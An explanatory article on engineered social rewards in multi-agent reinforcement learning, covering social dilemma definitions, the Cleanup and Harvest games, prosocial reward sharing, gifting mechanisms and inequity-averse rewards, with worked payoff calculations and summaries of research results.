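# Engineered social rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning

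## How learning agents are rewarded, and the games that test cooperation

Engineered social rewards are extra terms that researchers add to a learning program's reward so that it takes other learners into account. They are used in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Programs that pursue only their own scores tend to deplete common resources and leave shared work undone. Since about 2017, researchers, many of them at Google's laboratory DeepMind, have tried to fix this with rewards modeled on social motives. A program may share in another's gains, lose reward when outcomes are unequal, or receive rewards that depend on its influence or reputation.

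### Learning from reward

In the experiments that follow, an agent is a program that steers a figure around a small grid. At every step it receives an observation, usually an image of nearby squares, and picks an action such as stepping forward, turning or firing a beam. The environment changes in response and gives the agent a numerical reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from an observation. A neural network stores the policy, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

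Agents are trained to maximize the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a common choice in this literature, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

When several agents share an environment, the setting becomes a Markov game, in which the next state depends on all their actions and each agent receives its own reward. In the partially observable version, each agent sees only its own surroundings. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained their agents as independent learners, and much later work has done the same. Each agent has its own network, learns from its own experience, and treats the others as part of the environment without reasoning about how they learn. To each agent, the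 environment therefore appears to keep changing as the other agents' policies change.

### What makes a game a social dilemma

In the textbook social dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and there are four possible payoffs. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. Leibo and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma if R exceeds both P and S, if 2R exceeds T + S (so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other), and if players are tempted to defect by greed, fear or both. Greed is present when T > R, meaning a player gets more by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating too. Fear is present when P > S, meaning a player gets more from mutual defection than from being the only one to cooperate. Their Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 3, P = 1, S = 0, T = 4) has both.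 With payoffs in the same order, Chicken (3, 0, 1, 4) has only greed and Stag Hunt (4, 1, 0, 3) has only fear.

A matrix of this kind represents cooperation as a single move, but looking after a fishery takes many. Leibo and colleagues argued that cooperation is a property of policies, carried out over many steps and often a matter of degree. They defined a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game with separate sets of cooperating and defecting policies, whose long-run returns satisfy the same inequalities as the matrix payoffs. To sort policies into these sets, a researcher needs a measure of behavior, such as how often an agent fires its beam, and a threshold. Some policies may fall into neither set.

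*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extended the definition to N players. R_c(k) is the average return of the cooperators when k players cooperate, and R_d(k) is that of the defectors. The definition requires that players earn more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, R_c(N) > R_d(0), and more than a lone cooperator earns among defectors. Fear, greed or both must also give players a reason to defect.

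A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, shows these incentives in one graph. The horizontal axis gives the number ℓ of other players who cooperate. One line shows what the remaining player earns by cooperating, R_c(ℓ + 1), and the other shows what it earns by defecting, R_d(ℓ). If the defection line is higher at the left, where few others cooperate, the game has fear. If it is higher at the right, where most others cooperate, the game has greed. For the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the cooperation line climbs from 0 to 3 and the defection line from 1 to 4. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other does, but if both defect, each earns 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

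### Cleanup and Harvest

Two games recur throughout this literature, and many later papers start from the versions by Hughes and colleagues. In both, five agents move on a grid. Each agent sees an area of 15 by 15 squares and gets 1 point for every apple it collects.

Cleanup is a public goods problem, in which somebody has to give up reward to provide what everyone uses. Apples grow in an orchard, at a rate that depends on how much waste is in a river some distance away. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 per step until it covers 40 percent of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and stop growing when it reaches that limit. (The paper's appendix prints the growth formula the wrong way round, with more apples for a dirtier river, but the main text is clear.) Each episode begins with the river past the limit, so nobody eats until somebody has cleaned. Cleaning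 earns no reward in itself and takes the agent away from the orchard, where those who stayed behind collect the apples.

Harvest is a commons problem in which agents are tempted to take too many apples. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced an earlier version of the game to study overuse of fisheries and pastures. An apple can grow back on an empty square only if other apples are within two squares of it. The chance per step is 0.005 with one such apple, 0.02 with two, and 0.05 with three or more. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

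The average wait for an apple to regrow is one divided by its chance of regrowing at each step, or 20 steps in a dense patch, 50 with two neighbors and 200 with one. With no neighbors, the apple never regrows. In an isolated two-by-two block, each apple has the other three within range. An agent that eats one apple at a time, waiting about 20 steps for it to regrow, can eat about 50 in an episode. An agent that strips the block gets 4, and nothing regrows until the next episode. Even with discounting at γ = 0.99, waiting is worth nearly 6 apples (ignoring the time spent moving) and stripping just under 4, so an agent with the block to itself should wait. If five agents share the block, a fifth of the harvest from waiting is worth about 1.2 apples, while the first agent to strip the block still gets 4.

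Both games also give every agent a fining beam. When an agent hits another with the beam, it loses 1 point and the other loses 50. Agents can use the beam to punish others, but the rules also let them hit agents that don't deserve it.

To confirm that these games are dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues needed agents that would reliably cooperate or defect. In Harvest, they made cooperators by preventing some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they made defectors by removing some agents' ability to clean, and cooperators by giving the rest a small group reward. The resulting Schelling diagrams met the conditions for a social dilemma. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on faster versions of the games, using cooperators trained on the group's reward and defectors trained on their own. Its Clean Up shows greed, because apples grow only when at least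 three agents clean, but once enough are cleaning, another agent earns more by picking apples. Its open-field Harvest shows fear, because a single defector badly hurts everyone. The defector takes the last apple in each patch, while the cooperators, who have learned to hold back, get little.

### Why selfish learners fail

The extrinsic reward is the reward an agent receives from the game. An agent that trains only on its own extrinsic reward is a selfish learner, and it is the baseline for what follows.

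Perolat and colleagues studied such learners in their commons game. At first the agents wandered at random and ate whatever apples they came across, and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 episodes, the agents had become so good at harvesting that the stock collapsed in every episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.

In that game, the beam removed its target from play for 25 steps, whereas a fine takes points from its target and leaves it free to go on eating. The agents then learned to knock each other out, and the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level because fewer agents were eating at any one time. With the beam disabled, the agents' use of the apples stayed much less sustainable. Selfish agents can thus stumble into a workable, though rather bleak, arrangement if the rules allow one.

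More recent tests also found that selfish learners do poorly, though how poorly depends on the game. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, selfish learners scored 0 in Clean Up and 67 in open-field Harvest, where agents that shared one common reward scored 420. The gap was smaller in Coop Mining, a game in which an agent can dig up iron alone but needs partners for gold. Selfish learners scored 446 there, compared with 726 for agents that shared a common reward.

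Hughes and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. The first is the problem of collective action. An agent that restrains itself in Harvest takes the whole loss itself, and the apples it spares go mostly to others. Perolat and colleagues point out that even an agent that understood this problem could not change the outcome by holding back on its own. Similarly, in Cleanup an agent would have to learn to clean, and the group would have to settle on who cleans and when.

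The other difficulty is temporal credit assignment, the task of working out which past action caused a present gain or loss. Eating an apple brings a reward at once, but the resulting lack of apples appears perhaps hundreds of steps later, mixed up with the effects of everything the other agents did in the meantime. Learning algorithms handle such delayed and noisy connections badly. Delay alone does not seem to prevent learning, because a single agent in Perolat and colleagues' experiments learned to harvest sustainably when it had a map to itself. However, that map was small, and there were no other agents to obscure the connection.

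Giving every agent the group's total reward removes the conflict of interest but makes the credit assignment problem worse. Each agent is now rewarded even for apples it had nothing to do with, so it may learn to sit still while the others work. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem.

### Rewards that leave the game alone, and rewards that change it

The alternative is to leave each agent its own reward and add something to it. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the sum in a form that fits most of the field:

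total reward = α × extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

The weights α and β set how much each part of the reward counts. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that "intrinsic" covers any interpretable term added to a reward function. Designers often choose the added term by hand, and the word does not imply that the agent came up with the motive. Mathematically, the added term is just more reward. Calling it intrinsic means choosing to interpret it as a mechanism inside the agent instead of a feature of the outside world.

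Adding reward is an old trick, known as reward shaping, and engineers originally used it for speed. A robot that earns a point only for scoring a goal learns slowly, so its trainer pays it a little for getting near the ball. The danger is that the robot learns to hover near the ball. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one form of bonus avoids this. The trainer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays for each move from s to s′ the amount

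F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent is rewarded when it reaches a better state and penalized when it leaves one. Over a whole episode, the discounted rewards and penalties cancel in pairs. For example, the potential of the second state is added at the first step and subtracted at the next. Since terminal states have potential zero, all that remains is −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential. This remainder is the same whatever the agent does, so adding it to every policy's return does not change which policy is best.

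The same argument applies to games. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. When the other policies are fixed, the remaining player faces an ordinary single-agent problem, so shaping does not change its best replies. *ARMS* (2026) notes, in a proof for a wider class of reward changes, that if no player's best replies change, the equilibria don't change either. Devlin and Kudenko published the result for potential-based shaping in 2011. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi also proved it in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014), and added a converse, that any bonus without this form may change the equilibria of some game. Later work extended the guarantee to potentials that change during training, and *MARS-RA* (2026) builds on it.

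The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the game's equilibria, but not how the agents will learn. *SAT-MARL* (2020) observes that shaping can make a group's performance better or worse. Shaping may well affect which equilibrium the agents find in a game that has several, such as Stag Hunt. If every equilibrium is bad, potential-based shaping can only help the agents reach a bad one sooner.

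Social rewards generally lack the protected form, and they would not be useful if they had it. If each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma also receives half of the other player's payoff, cooperating against a cooperator is worth 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 and defecting 4 + 0 = 4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 0 + 2 = 2 and defecting 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Cooperation is now the better choice in both cases, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. The bonus does not cancel out, because it depends on what the other player received and is never subtracted later. A penalty that lasts as long as earnings stay unequal does not cancel out either. Agents with such rewards may cooperate rationally, but they are playing a game the designer has changed.

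### Counting the results

Success is still measured in the original game, usually by the collective return, which is the total extrinsic reward of all agents in an episode. This total excludes intrinsic reward, so a designer cannot raise the score simply by giving agents more of it. It does include fines, so a group whose members fine each other heavily can collect plenty of food and still score badly.

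A total can hide a great deal. Researchers therefore also report equality, which is one minus the Gini coefficient, the standard measure of income inequality. For N agents with individual returns R₁ to R_N,

equality = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Five agents with identical positive returns score 1. If one agent has everything and the other four nothing, the score is 0.2. Heavy fines can make some returns negative, which makes the score hard to interpret. Jaques and colleagues trained agents on their own reward plus a weighted sum of everyone else's. The best of these groups earned high collective returns but shared them unequally. In Cleanup, they found no solution worth more than 20 points in which all five agents finished above zero.

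Scores from different papers cannot be ranked against each other, even when the game has the same name. Perolat and colleagues' apples grow back with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, while Hughes and colleagues (2018) used 0.005, 0.02 and 0.05. The beam and the learning algorithm also differ. Even the penalty for a missed shot is uncertain, since Hughes and colleagues give none, while Jaques and colleagues describe a beam that loses the player a point when fired. The 2018 paper describes its collective return as an average over players, but its formula adds up the players' returns and divides by the length of the episode. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, complained that the lack of a standard test made like-for-like comparison difficult, and offered a suite of games scored by the average return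 per player. Variants have multiplied since. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a normalized score of 1.63 for its best agent in open-field Harvest, with five copies of that agent playing alongside two exploiters. Guo and colleagues' 420 comes from a game of the same name, but neither score can be converted into the other. Comparisons are more reliable within a single paper, between agents trained on the same map and scored in the same way.

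## Agents rewarded for a partner's gains

The simplest social reward gives an agent a share of what others earn. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, asked when such a share helps a pair of learners, and whether it helps to give it to only one of them. Their prosocial agent i, paired with a partner j, trains on

Uᵢ = (1 − α)Rᵢ + αRⱼ

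where Rᵢ is its own extrinsic reward and Rⱼ is its partner's. At α = 0 the agent is a selfish learner. At α = 0.5 it weighs both rewards equally, which leads to the same choices as training on their sum. Above 0.5 an agent may give up more than its partner gains, so the experiments used only 0 and 0.5.

### Why sharing helps in a Stag Hunt

Suppose two hunters each get 4 if both go after a stag. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0, and one who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Both do best by hunting the stag together, and neither gains by switching to hare, so the only obstacle is doubt about the partner. If p is the chance that the partner hunts stag, a selfish hunter expects 4p from stag and 3 from hare, and so should hunt stag only if p is above 0.75.

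Now let the agent train on the sum of both payoffs. The sum is 8 if both hunt stag, 3 if only one does, and 6 if both hunt hare. Stag is then worth 8p + 3(1 − p) and hare 3p + 6(1 − p), so stag is better once p passes 0.375. The general formula for the threshold, from Peysakhovich and Lerer's appendix, is

p* = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c)

Here h is the payoff for hunting stag together, g for hunting it alone, c for taking hare while the partner hunts stag, and m for taking hare when the partner does too. Because c is larger than g, raising α always lowers the threshold.

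Peysakhovich and Lerer assume that each agent starts with a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt stag, plays its best reply, and adjusts the belief after seeing what the partner did. If both beliefs start above the agents' thresholds, both agents hunt stag, which raises both beliefs, so they keep hunting stag. If both start below, the agents settle on hare. If one starts above and the other below, the result depends on how fast each agent learns. The set of starting points that lead to an outcome is its basin of attraction.

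If starting beliefs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, two selfish agents are sure to end up hunting stag from 6% of starting points and hare from 56%. Making one agent prosocial changes these figures to 16% and 28%, and making both prosocial changes them to 39% and 14%.

The prosocial agent may therefore earn more for itself, because a pair that settles on stag gets 4 each instead of 3. A designer who controls one agent, and cares only about that agent's score, could still benefit from training it partly on its partner's reward. By the theorem, a large enough α makes stag the best choice whatever the agent believes its partner will do. In this example, however, α must be 1, which means the agent ignores its own payoff. Equal weighting makes stag more likely but does not guarantee it.

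### From matrices to pixels

The first experiment used a matrix game that paid 2 for a joint stag hunt and 1 for hare, and varied the payoff for hunting stag alone. Selfish pairs did poorly when hunting stag alone brought a large loss. One prosocial agent helped almost as much as two, though some pairs still settled on hare. The formula may explain these results, since a selfish agent's threshold in this game climbs toward 1 as the lone hunter's loss grows, while the threshold of an agent with α = 0.5 stays below 0.5.

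Coordination was harder to improve in larger groups. On a star-shaped network, where four agents each played only with a fifth at the center, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted stag. Making one agent prosocial had little effect when all five played with each other. In a "weak-link" game, each of five players chose an effort from 0 to 5 and received a multiple of the group's lowest effort, minus a penalty for its own effort. The players coordinated badly even when all five were prosocial.

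Peysakhovich and Lerer then trained neural networks on images of small games with a similar structure. In a Stag Hunt on a 5 by 5 grid, a plant was worth 1 point, and a stag was worth 5 to each agent if both stepped on it at the same time. An agent that met the stag alone lost points. Training ran for 200,000 episodes. The most demanding test was a version of the Atari game Pong, learned from 42 by 42 pixel images over 380,000 games. Each time a player hit the ball, both gained a point. When a player missed, its partner lost points in proportion to the length of the rally, so each hit raised the penalty a player would face if its partner missed.

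Prosocial rewards generally helped pairs reach the better outcomes in these games too, but the benefit of having just one prosocial agent varied. It was small in the grid Stag Hunt, where the stag chased the nearest agent. Early in training, that agent usually met the stag alone and learned to run away, whether or not it was prosocial. One prosocial agent helped more in Harvest, a game about waiting for plants to ripen (unrelated to the apple game of the same name). Agents moving at random often came across ripe plants, which gave both players a reward, and once one agent had learned to wait, the other learned it easily.

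### A lone sharer in a Prisoner's Dilemma

All of this depends on the partner's own reward favoring the joint outcome. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner gets more by defecting against a cooperator. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

An agent that trains on the summed payoff gets 6 for cooperating with a cooperator and 5 for defecting. Against a defector, it gets 5 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. It therefore cooperates whatever its partner does. A selfish partner learns to defect, since it then gets 5 instead of 3. Once the pair settles into this pattern, the prosocial agent gets 0 in the actual game, compared with the 1 it would have gotten as a selfish learner. More training will not fix this, because defecting would lower the agent's summed reward from 5 to 2. Peysakhovich and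 Lerer acknowledge that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, and that selfish play is also better against a partner that cannot adapt.

A smaller share does not solve the problem. With these payoffs, an agent facing a defector receives 5α for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates once α exceeds 0.2. Against a cooperator, it receives 3 for cooperating and 5(1 − α) for defecting, so it cooperates only once α exceeds 0.4. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the agent cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators.

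### Agents that starve for the group

If every agent has a prosocial reward, nobody is left to do the exploiting. Jaques and colleagues tested this with groups of five in Cleanup and Harvest. Each agent k trained on its own extrinsic reward eₖ plus a weighted sum of the others':

rₖ = eₖ + η Σᵢ≠ₖ eᵢ

Of the η values tested between 0 and 2, 0.85 gave the highest collective return in both games. As mentioned earlier, groups with this value had high totals in Cleanup, but some of their agents got nothing.

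Such outcomes are unsurprising given the formula. At η = 0.85, an apple is worth 1 to the agent that eats it and 0.85 to each of the others. An agent that cleans all day while the others eat 100 apples gets nothing from the game, but its training reward is 85, so training does not push it to behave differently. The formula also has no term for how evenly the apples are divided, so if it is efficient for some agents to stay at the river for good, training will tend to keep them there.

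A high collective return can result from one agent's failure to learn. In some Harvest runs, one agent never learned to collect apples, and the collective return rose because the other four had one fewer competitor and found it easier to harvest sustainably. Jaques and colleagues excluded those runs from their main results.

Sharing reward also makes learning harder. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, found that spurious reward was one of two problems in teams trained on a single joint reward. Spurious reward is reward for something a teammate did, often out of the agent's sight. If five agents each eat an apple every ten steps and η = 0.85, more than three quarters of an agent's training reward comes from apples that others ate. Training credits some of that reward to the agent's own actions at the time, even if those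 actions didn't help the others eat.

The other problem was the lazy agent. Besides being rewarded for others' work, an agent can become lazy because a teammate has already learned to do the job well. Its early, clumsy attempts get in the teammate's way and lower the joint reward, so it learns to keep still. Sunehag and colleagues trained their networks to split the team's expected return into a part for each agent, which improved results. Their teams, however, lacked the conflicting interests that are part of the problem in a social dilemma.

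Sharing rewards can work worse than selfishness when the dilemma is mild. *Beyond Mandatory Federations* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared learners in three games about dividing limited resources. Independent selfish learners were among the best in collective return, while a version trained on the group's average reward earned less. There was less conflict for the shared reward to remove in these games, and the agents still had to learn from a noisier signal.

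### Letting agents hand reward over

A designer can also let agents choose when to share reward. In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) added a second beam to Perolat and colleagues' version of Harvest, played by ten agents. An agent could use this beam to split a gift of 1 point among all agents within range. They compared three rules for where the point came from. Under the zero-sum rule, the giver lost the point. Under the other two, the point came from a separate budget that the giver could not use for itself. This budget was either 40 points per episode or 1 point for every two apples the giver had collected.

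Only the zero-sum rule prevented the collapse that selfish learners go through in this game. With no gifts, or with either budget, returns slumped from about episode 1,500 to episode 3,500. Agents under the zero-sum rule had a brief dip in returns and reached their final level about 2,000 episodes earlier than the others.

Generosity had surprisingly little to do with this result. The algorithm makes agents take random actions during training, so they sometimes gave points away by accident. Lupu and Precup think that the agents learned to knock others out with the tagging beam partly to avoid these losses. The agents could therefore already aim well when the apples began to run short, and could remove some of their competitors. Zero-sum givers also showed some sign of real restraint, becoming greedy more slowly when both beams were turned off for a test. But they still became greedy, and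 agents in every group almost stopped giving, because each agent does best by keeping its points and accepting everyone else's. The agents also looked identical, so they had no way to single out those that took without giving.

Gifts may be more useful where the only obstacle to cooperation is doubt about what the partner will do. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) applied them to games like the Stag Hunt, where a gift can make it less risky for the partner to hunt stag. In the example with payoffs of 4, 0 and 3, if an agent could count on a gift of 1 whenever it hunted stag, it would need only a 0.5 chance that its partner joined in to make hunting stag worthwhile, instead of 0.75. According to the paper, gifts can also create new equilibria in which one agent cooperates only as long as it keeps receiving them.

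*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) identified a reason standard algorithms use gifts badly. An agent learns from the reward it collects within an episode, but a gift changes the recipient's behavior only after many updates, usually several episodes later, so the giver's algorithm has no way to connect that change to the gift.

Their agents therefore had a separate network for gifts. It took in the agent's observation and the others' actions, and put out a reward for each of the others. Training repeated a short cycle:

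1. The agents play an episode, and each updates its policy using its extrinsic reward plus the gifts it received.
2. They play another episode with the updated policies.
3. Each giver adjusts its gift network to raise its own extrinsic return in the second episode, minus a charge for what it gave in the first.

The third step uses the chain rule. If η now stands for the settings of agent i's gift network, θⱼ for agent j's updated policy and Jᵢ for agent i's extrinsic return, then

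change in Jᵢ with η = Σⱼ (change in θⱼ with η) × (change in Jᵢ with θⱼ)

The first factor measures how the gifts altered what agent j learned, and the second how much that helped the giver.

Yang and colleagues tested this in Escape Room, a game in which an agent gets a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if enough other agents pull a lever, and each of them loses 1 for doing so. Selfish learners never earned a positive return. When they were given an ordinary "give reward" action, they sometimes solved the game, but results varied widely from run to run. Agents with gift networks came close to the maximum total reward, which is 9 for two players and 8 for three. In a small version of Cleanup, one agent cleaned while the other ate almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their total reward approached that of a centrally trained pair and was higher than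 that of agents with a penalty for inequality.

A cleaner rewarded mainly through gifts still has a low return if only apples are counted. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) points out that the gifts do not come out of the giver's own reward. The charge in step 3 applies only to the gift network, not to the giver's policy. Because each giver is trained to increase its own return, it can also use gifts to exploit others. When Yang and colleagues paired one of their agents with an ordinary learner in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent rewarded the learner for cooperating and then defected against it. Two agents with gift networks, by contrast, came close to full mutual cooperation.

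### If agents cannot see each other's rewards

A designer can copy one agent's reward into another's training signal in a simulator, but this may be impossible outside one. Dong and colleagues object that requiring every agent to share private information is impractical, and that agents who do share it may be exploited. Even the most independent version of Yang and colleagues' design requires access to the other agents' individual rewards. Jaques and colleagues' reward for influencing others avoids the problem because it depends only on actions.

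Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, offer another way around it. They give the example of self-driving cars from different manufacturers, which have no reason to report their objectives to each other. One car could still watch what happens to another and judge it by its own experience. In their method, agent i trains a model fᵢ to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It then applies the same model to agent j:

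estimated reward of j = fᵢ(j's observation, j's action, j's next observation)

An agent that has earned 10 by leaving through the door will thus assign about 10 to another agent that it sees leaving.

Mohamed and colleagues used these estimates in two ways. The first adds them to the agent's reward, as in the designs above. The second keeps the reward unchanged but changes which actions get credit. Each agent already has a critic, a network that predicts future return. The method also applies agent i's critic to the other agents' observations, and reinforces agent i's actions when the others do better than the critic predicted. For example, if an agent strips a patch of apples, the others' predicted returns fall, and the agent becomes less likely to strip a patch again.

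Each design was trained from scratch eight times on three games. In a five-player Escape Room, agents that used the second method with a simple concern for others' gains reached the best possible total, 17, as did agents that could see the true rewards. In Clean Up, the two kinds of agent produced about the same amount. In Commons Harvest, with seven agents, those using the second method earned twice the collective return of selfish learners, but agents that saw the true rewards did better still. The reward estimates were weakest in that game. The 50-point fines dominated what the reward model learned, and it relied on image features that had not been trained to recognize rewards.

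The Clean Up runs also reproduced the starvation that Jaques and colleagues had found. Agents that trained on their own reward plus a share of the others' true rewards collected the most apples, 1,530 per episode, but the poorest agent got none, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. With estimated rewards and the second method, the poorest agent's return rose to 83, although the two poorest still did most of the cleaning. When the estimates were used to penalize inequality, each of the five agents took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning, but the total was about 12% lower.

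That result depended on the agents seeing the whole map. When each agent saw only a 15 by 15 window around itself, the performance of the design with the inequality penalty collapsed. The design relied on the critic to forecast the other agents' rewards, and the critic now had to make those forecasts from views of unfamiliar parts of the map. The method that changed only the credit for actions kept working.

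Agents that can't observe others' rewards still receive all the others' observations and actions during training, which rival car makers might be just as unwilling to share. Each agent estimates the others' rewards using a model of its own reward, so the estimates are accurate only if the agents value the same things. When Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth 2 points to two of the five agents in Clean Up, the agents kept cooperating, but those two ate about as many apples as the others and got about twice the return. Agents that saw the true rewards did not correct for the difference either. If agents earn their rewards from entirely different events, a model of one's own reward is not enough, and Mohamed and colleagues suggest correcting it by inferring the others' goals from their behavior.

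## Agents penalized for unequal rewards

An agent that receives a share of others' rewards benefits when the group's total rises, however unevenly the group divides it. Designers can also penalize the inequality itself, usually with a formula from economics. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) addresses evidence that people exploit a strong position in competitive markets but not in one-to-one bargaining. People also free-ride on others' contributions when they can, yet cooperation is stable once they can punish free riders, even though punishing reduces their own payoff. The paper shows that these findings are consistent with each other if some people care about equity. Whether the fair or the selfish people determine the outcome depends on the economic environment.

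### The penalty in a single round

Suppose N players receive payoffs r₁ to r_N. Player i's utility is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − [αᵢ / (N − 1)] Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ / (N − 1)] Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The α term (disadvantageous inequity aversion) penalizes an agent for earning less than others, and the β term (advantageous inequity aversion) penalizes it for earning more. Researchers loosely call them envy and guilt, though the names are not claims about feelings. Dividing by N − 1 averages the gaps over the other players. Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is larger than β, meaning most people mind being behind more than being ahead. Hughes and colleagues describe the evidence for this as mixed.

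*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) writes out the two-player case, with β between 0 and 1. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 3, P = 1, S = 0, T = 4), a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 while the partner gets 0, so its utility is 4 − 4β. Cooperating would give it 3, so cooperation is better once β exceeds 0.25. A player who cooperates with a defector has a utility of −4α, compared with 1 if it also defects. Guilt can therefore remove the game's greed, but envy adds to its fear. With enough guilt on both sides, the game becomes a Stag Hunt.

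### Keeping a running account of rewards

The formula assumes that everyone is paid once, at the same moment. In Cleanup or Harvest, two agents may each eat an apple every ten steps but never on the same step. A comparison of their rewards at each step would keep penalizing them for inequality, although they earn the same. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared a decaying sum of each agent's past rewards, called a trace:

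eᵢ(t) = γλ eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

Here γ is the discount factor, and λ sets how fast old rewards fade. If, for example, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.97, then γλ is about 0.96. Eating an apple adds 1 to the agent's trace, and that amount shrinks to 0.66 after ten steps and 0.13 after fifty. An agent that eats about one apple every three steps has a trace of around 8.

The agent trains on its extrinsic reward minus penalties for gaps between the traces:

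uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − [αᵢ / (N − 1)] Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − [βᵢ / (N − 1)] Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

The last term of the formula in the 2018 paper has a misprint, with eⱼ where eᵢ belongs. As printed, the term subtracts agent j's trace from itself, so guilt would always be zero. Mohamed and colleagues restate the penalty with the subscripts shown here. The 2018 paper's appendix also swaps the two letters, using α for guilt and β for envy, so anyone who copies the weights could apply them to the wrong terms.

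Hughes and colleagues tried a range of weights and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose that in Cleanup three foragers each have a trace of 8 and two cleaners each have 0. A forager is 8 ahead of each cleaner and level with the other foragers, so guilt lowers its reward by (0.05 / 4) × 16 = 0.2 per step. A cleaner is 8 behind each of the three foragers, so envy lowers its reward by (5 / 4) × 24 = 30 per step.

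An apple is worth 1 point and adds little to the guilt penalty at any one step, but it stays in the trace for many steps and adds to the penalty at each of them. With the values of γ and λ above, one more apple adds about 0.5 points of future guilt for a forager that is ahead of two others. If the forager is ahead of all four, the apple adds about 1 point, which cancels out its reward. The forager can reduce the penalty by eating less or by helping the others eat more. Cleaning the river does both, because the agent leaves the orchard while apples grow for those who stay.

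Envy, by contrast, can discourage a cleaner from cleaning, because more apples mostly benefit the foragers, who are already ahead, and this can increase the cleaner's penalty. The cleaner could instead reduce the penalty by eating apples or using the fining beam. Fining one forager takes 1 point from the cleaner and lowers the forager's trace from 8 to −42. With these weights, the cleaner's envy penalty immediately drops from 30 to about 24 per step, which more than makes up for the lost point. Even if the forager keeps eating as before, its trace stays below zero for about 45 steps.

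### Giving and taking apples

Hughes and colleagues checked the model on three small games based on the Dictator game. In that laboratory experiment, one person decides how much of a sum of money to give an anonymous stranger. A selfish person would give nothing, but most people give between 10% and 50%.

In the apple versions, two agents sat in separate rooms and could affect each other only by pressing a button. In Dictate apples, all the apples started in the left room, and the left agent could send whatever it had not yet eaten to the right room. In Give apples, the left agent started with twice as many apples as the right agent and could add apples to the right room at no cost to itself. In Take apples, the left agent also started with twice as many, and the right agent could destroy the apples the left agent had not yet collected.

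Selfish learners did not press the buttons, since pressing never earned them any apples. Agents with guilt pressed significantly more often in Give apples and Dictate apples, even though they could only lose by pressing in the latter. Agents with envy pressed the button in Take apples, which reduced the other agent's apples without increasing their own. The extended model thus reproduces the behavior that Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts, including spite.

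### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

The main experiments used groups of five in the two apple games and tested guilt and envy separately. Each agent could observe its surroundings and every player's trace.

In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents did far better than selfish learners, but envy brought no such improvement. Two of the five guilty agents came to clean large amounts of waste consistently, and the group's return was high.

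The results were reversed in Harvest. Guilt in all five agents produced only small gains in collective return, apples eaten and sustainability (the average time at which agents collect their rewards). Envy produced much larger gains, even with only one envious agent among four selfish ones. The envious agent fined those that took too many apples, and the group learned to harvest sustainably.

This policing took 51 points from the group with each hit, as much as 51 apples are worth. The envious groups ate many more apples than selfish learners did, but Hughes and colleagues call the result "grossly inefficient" because fines consumed so much of the gain. They point out that people in laboratory games also destroy a lot of value by punishing each other.

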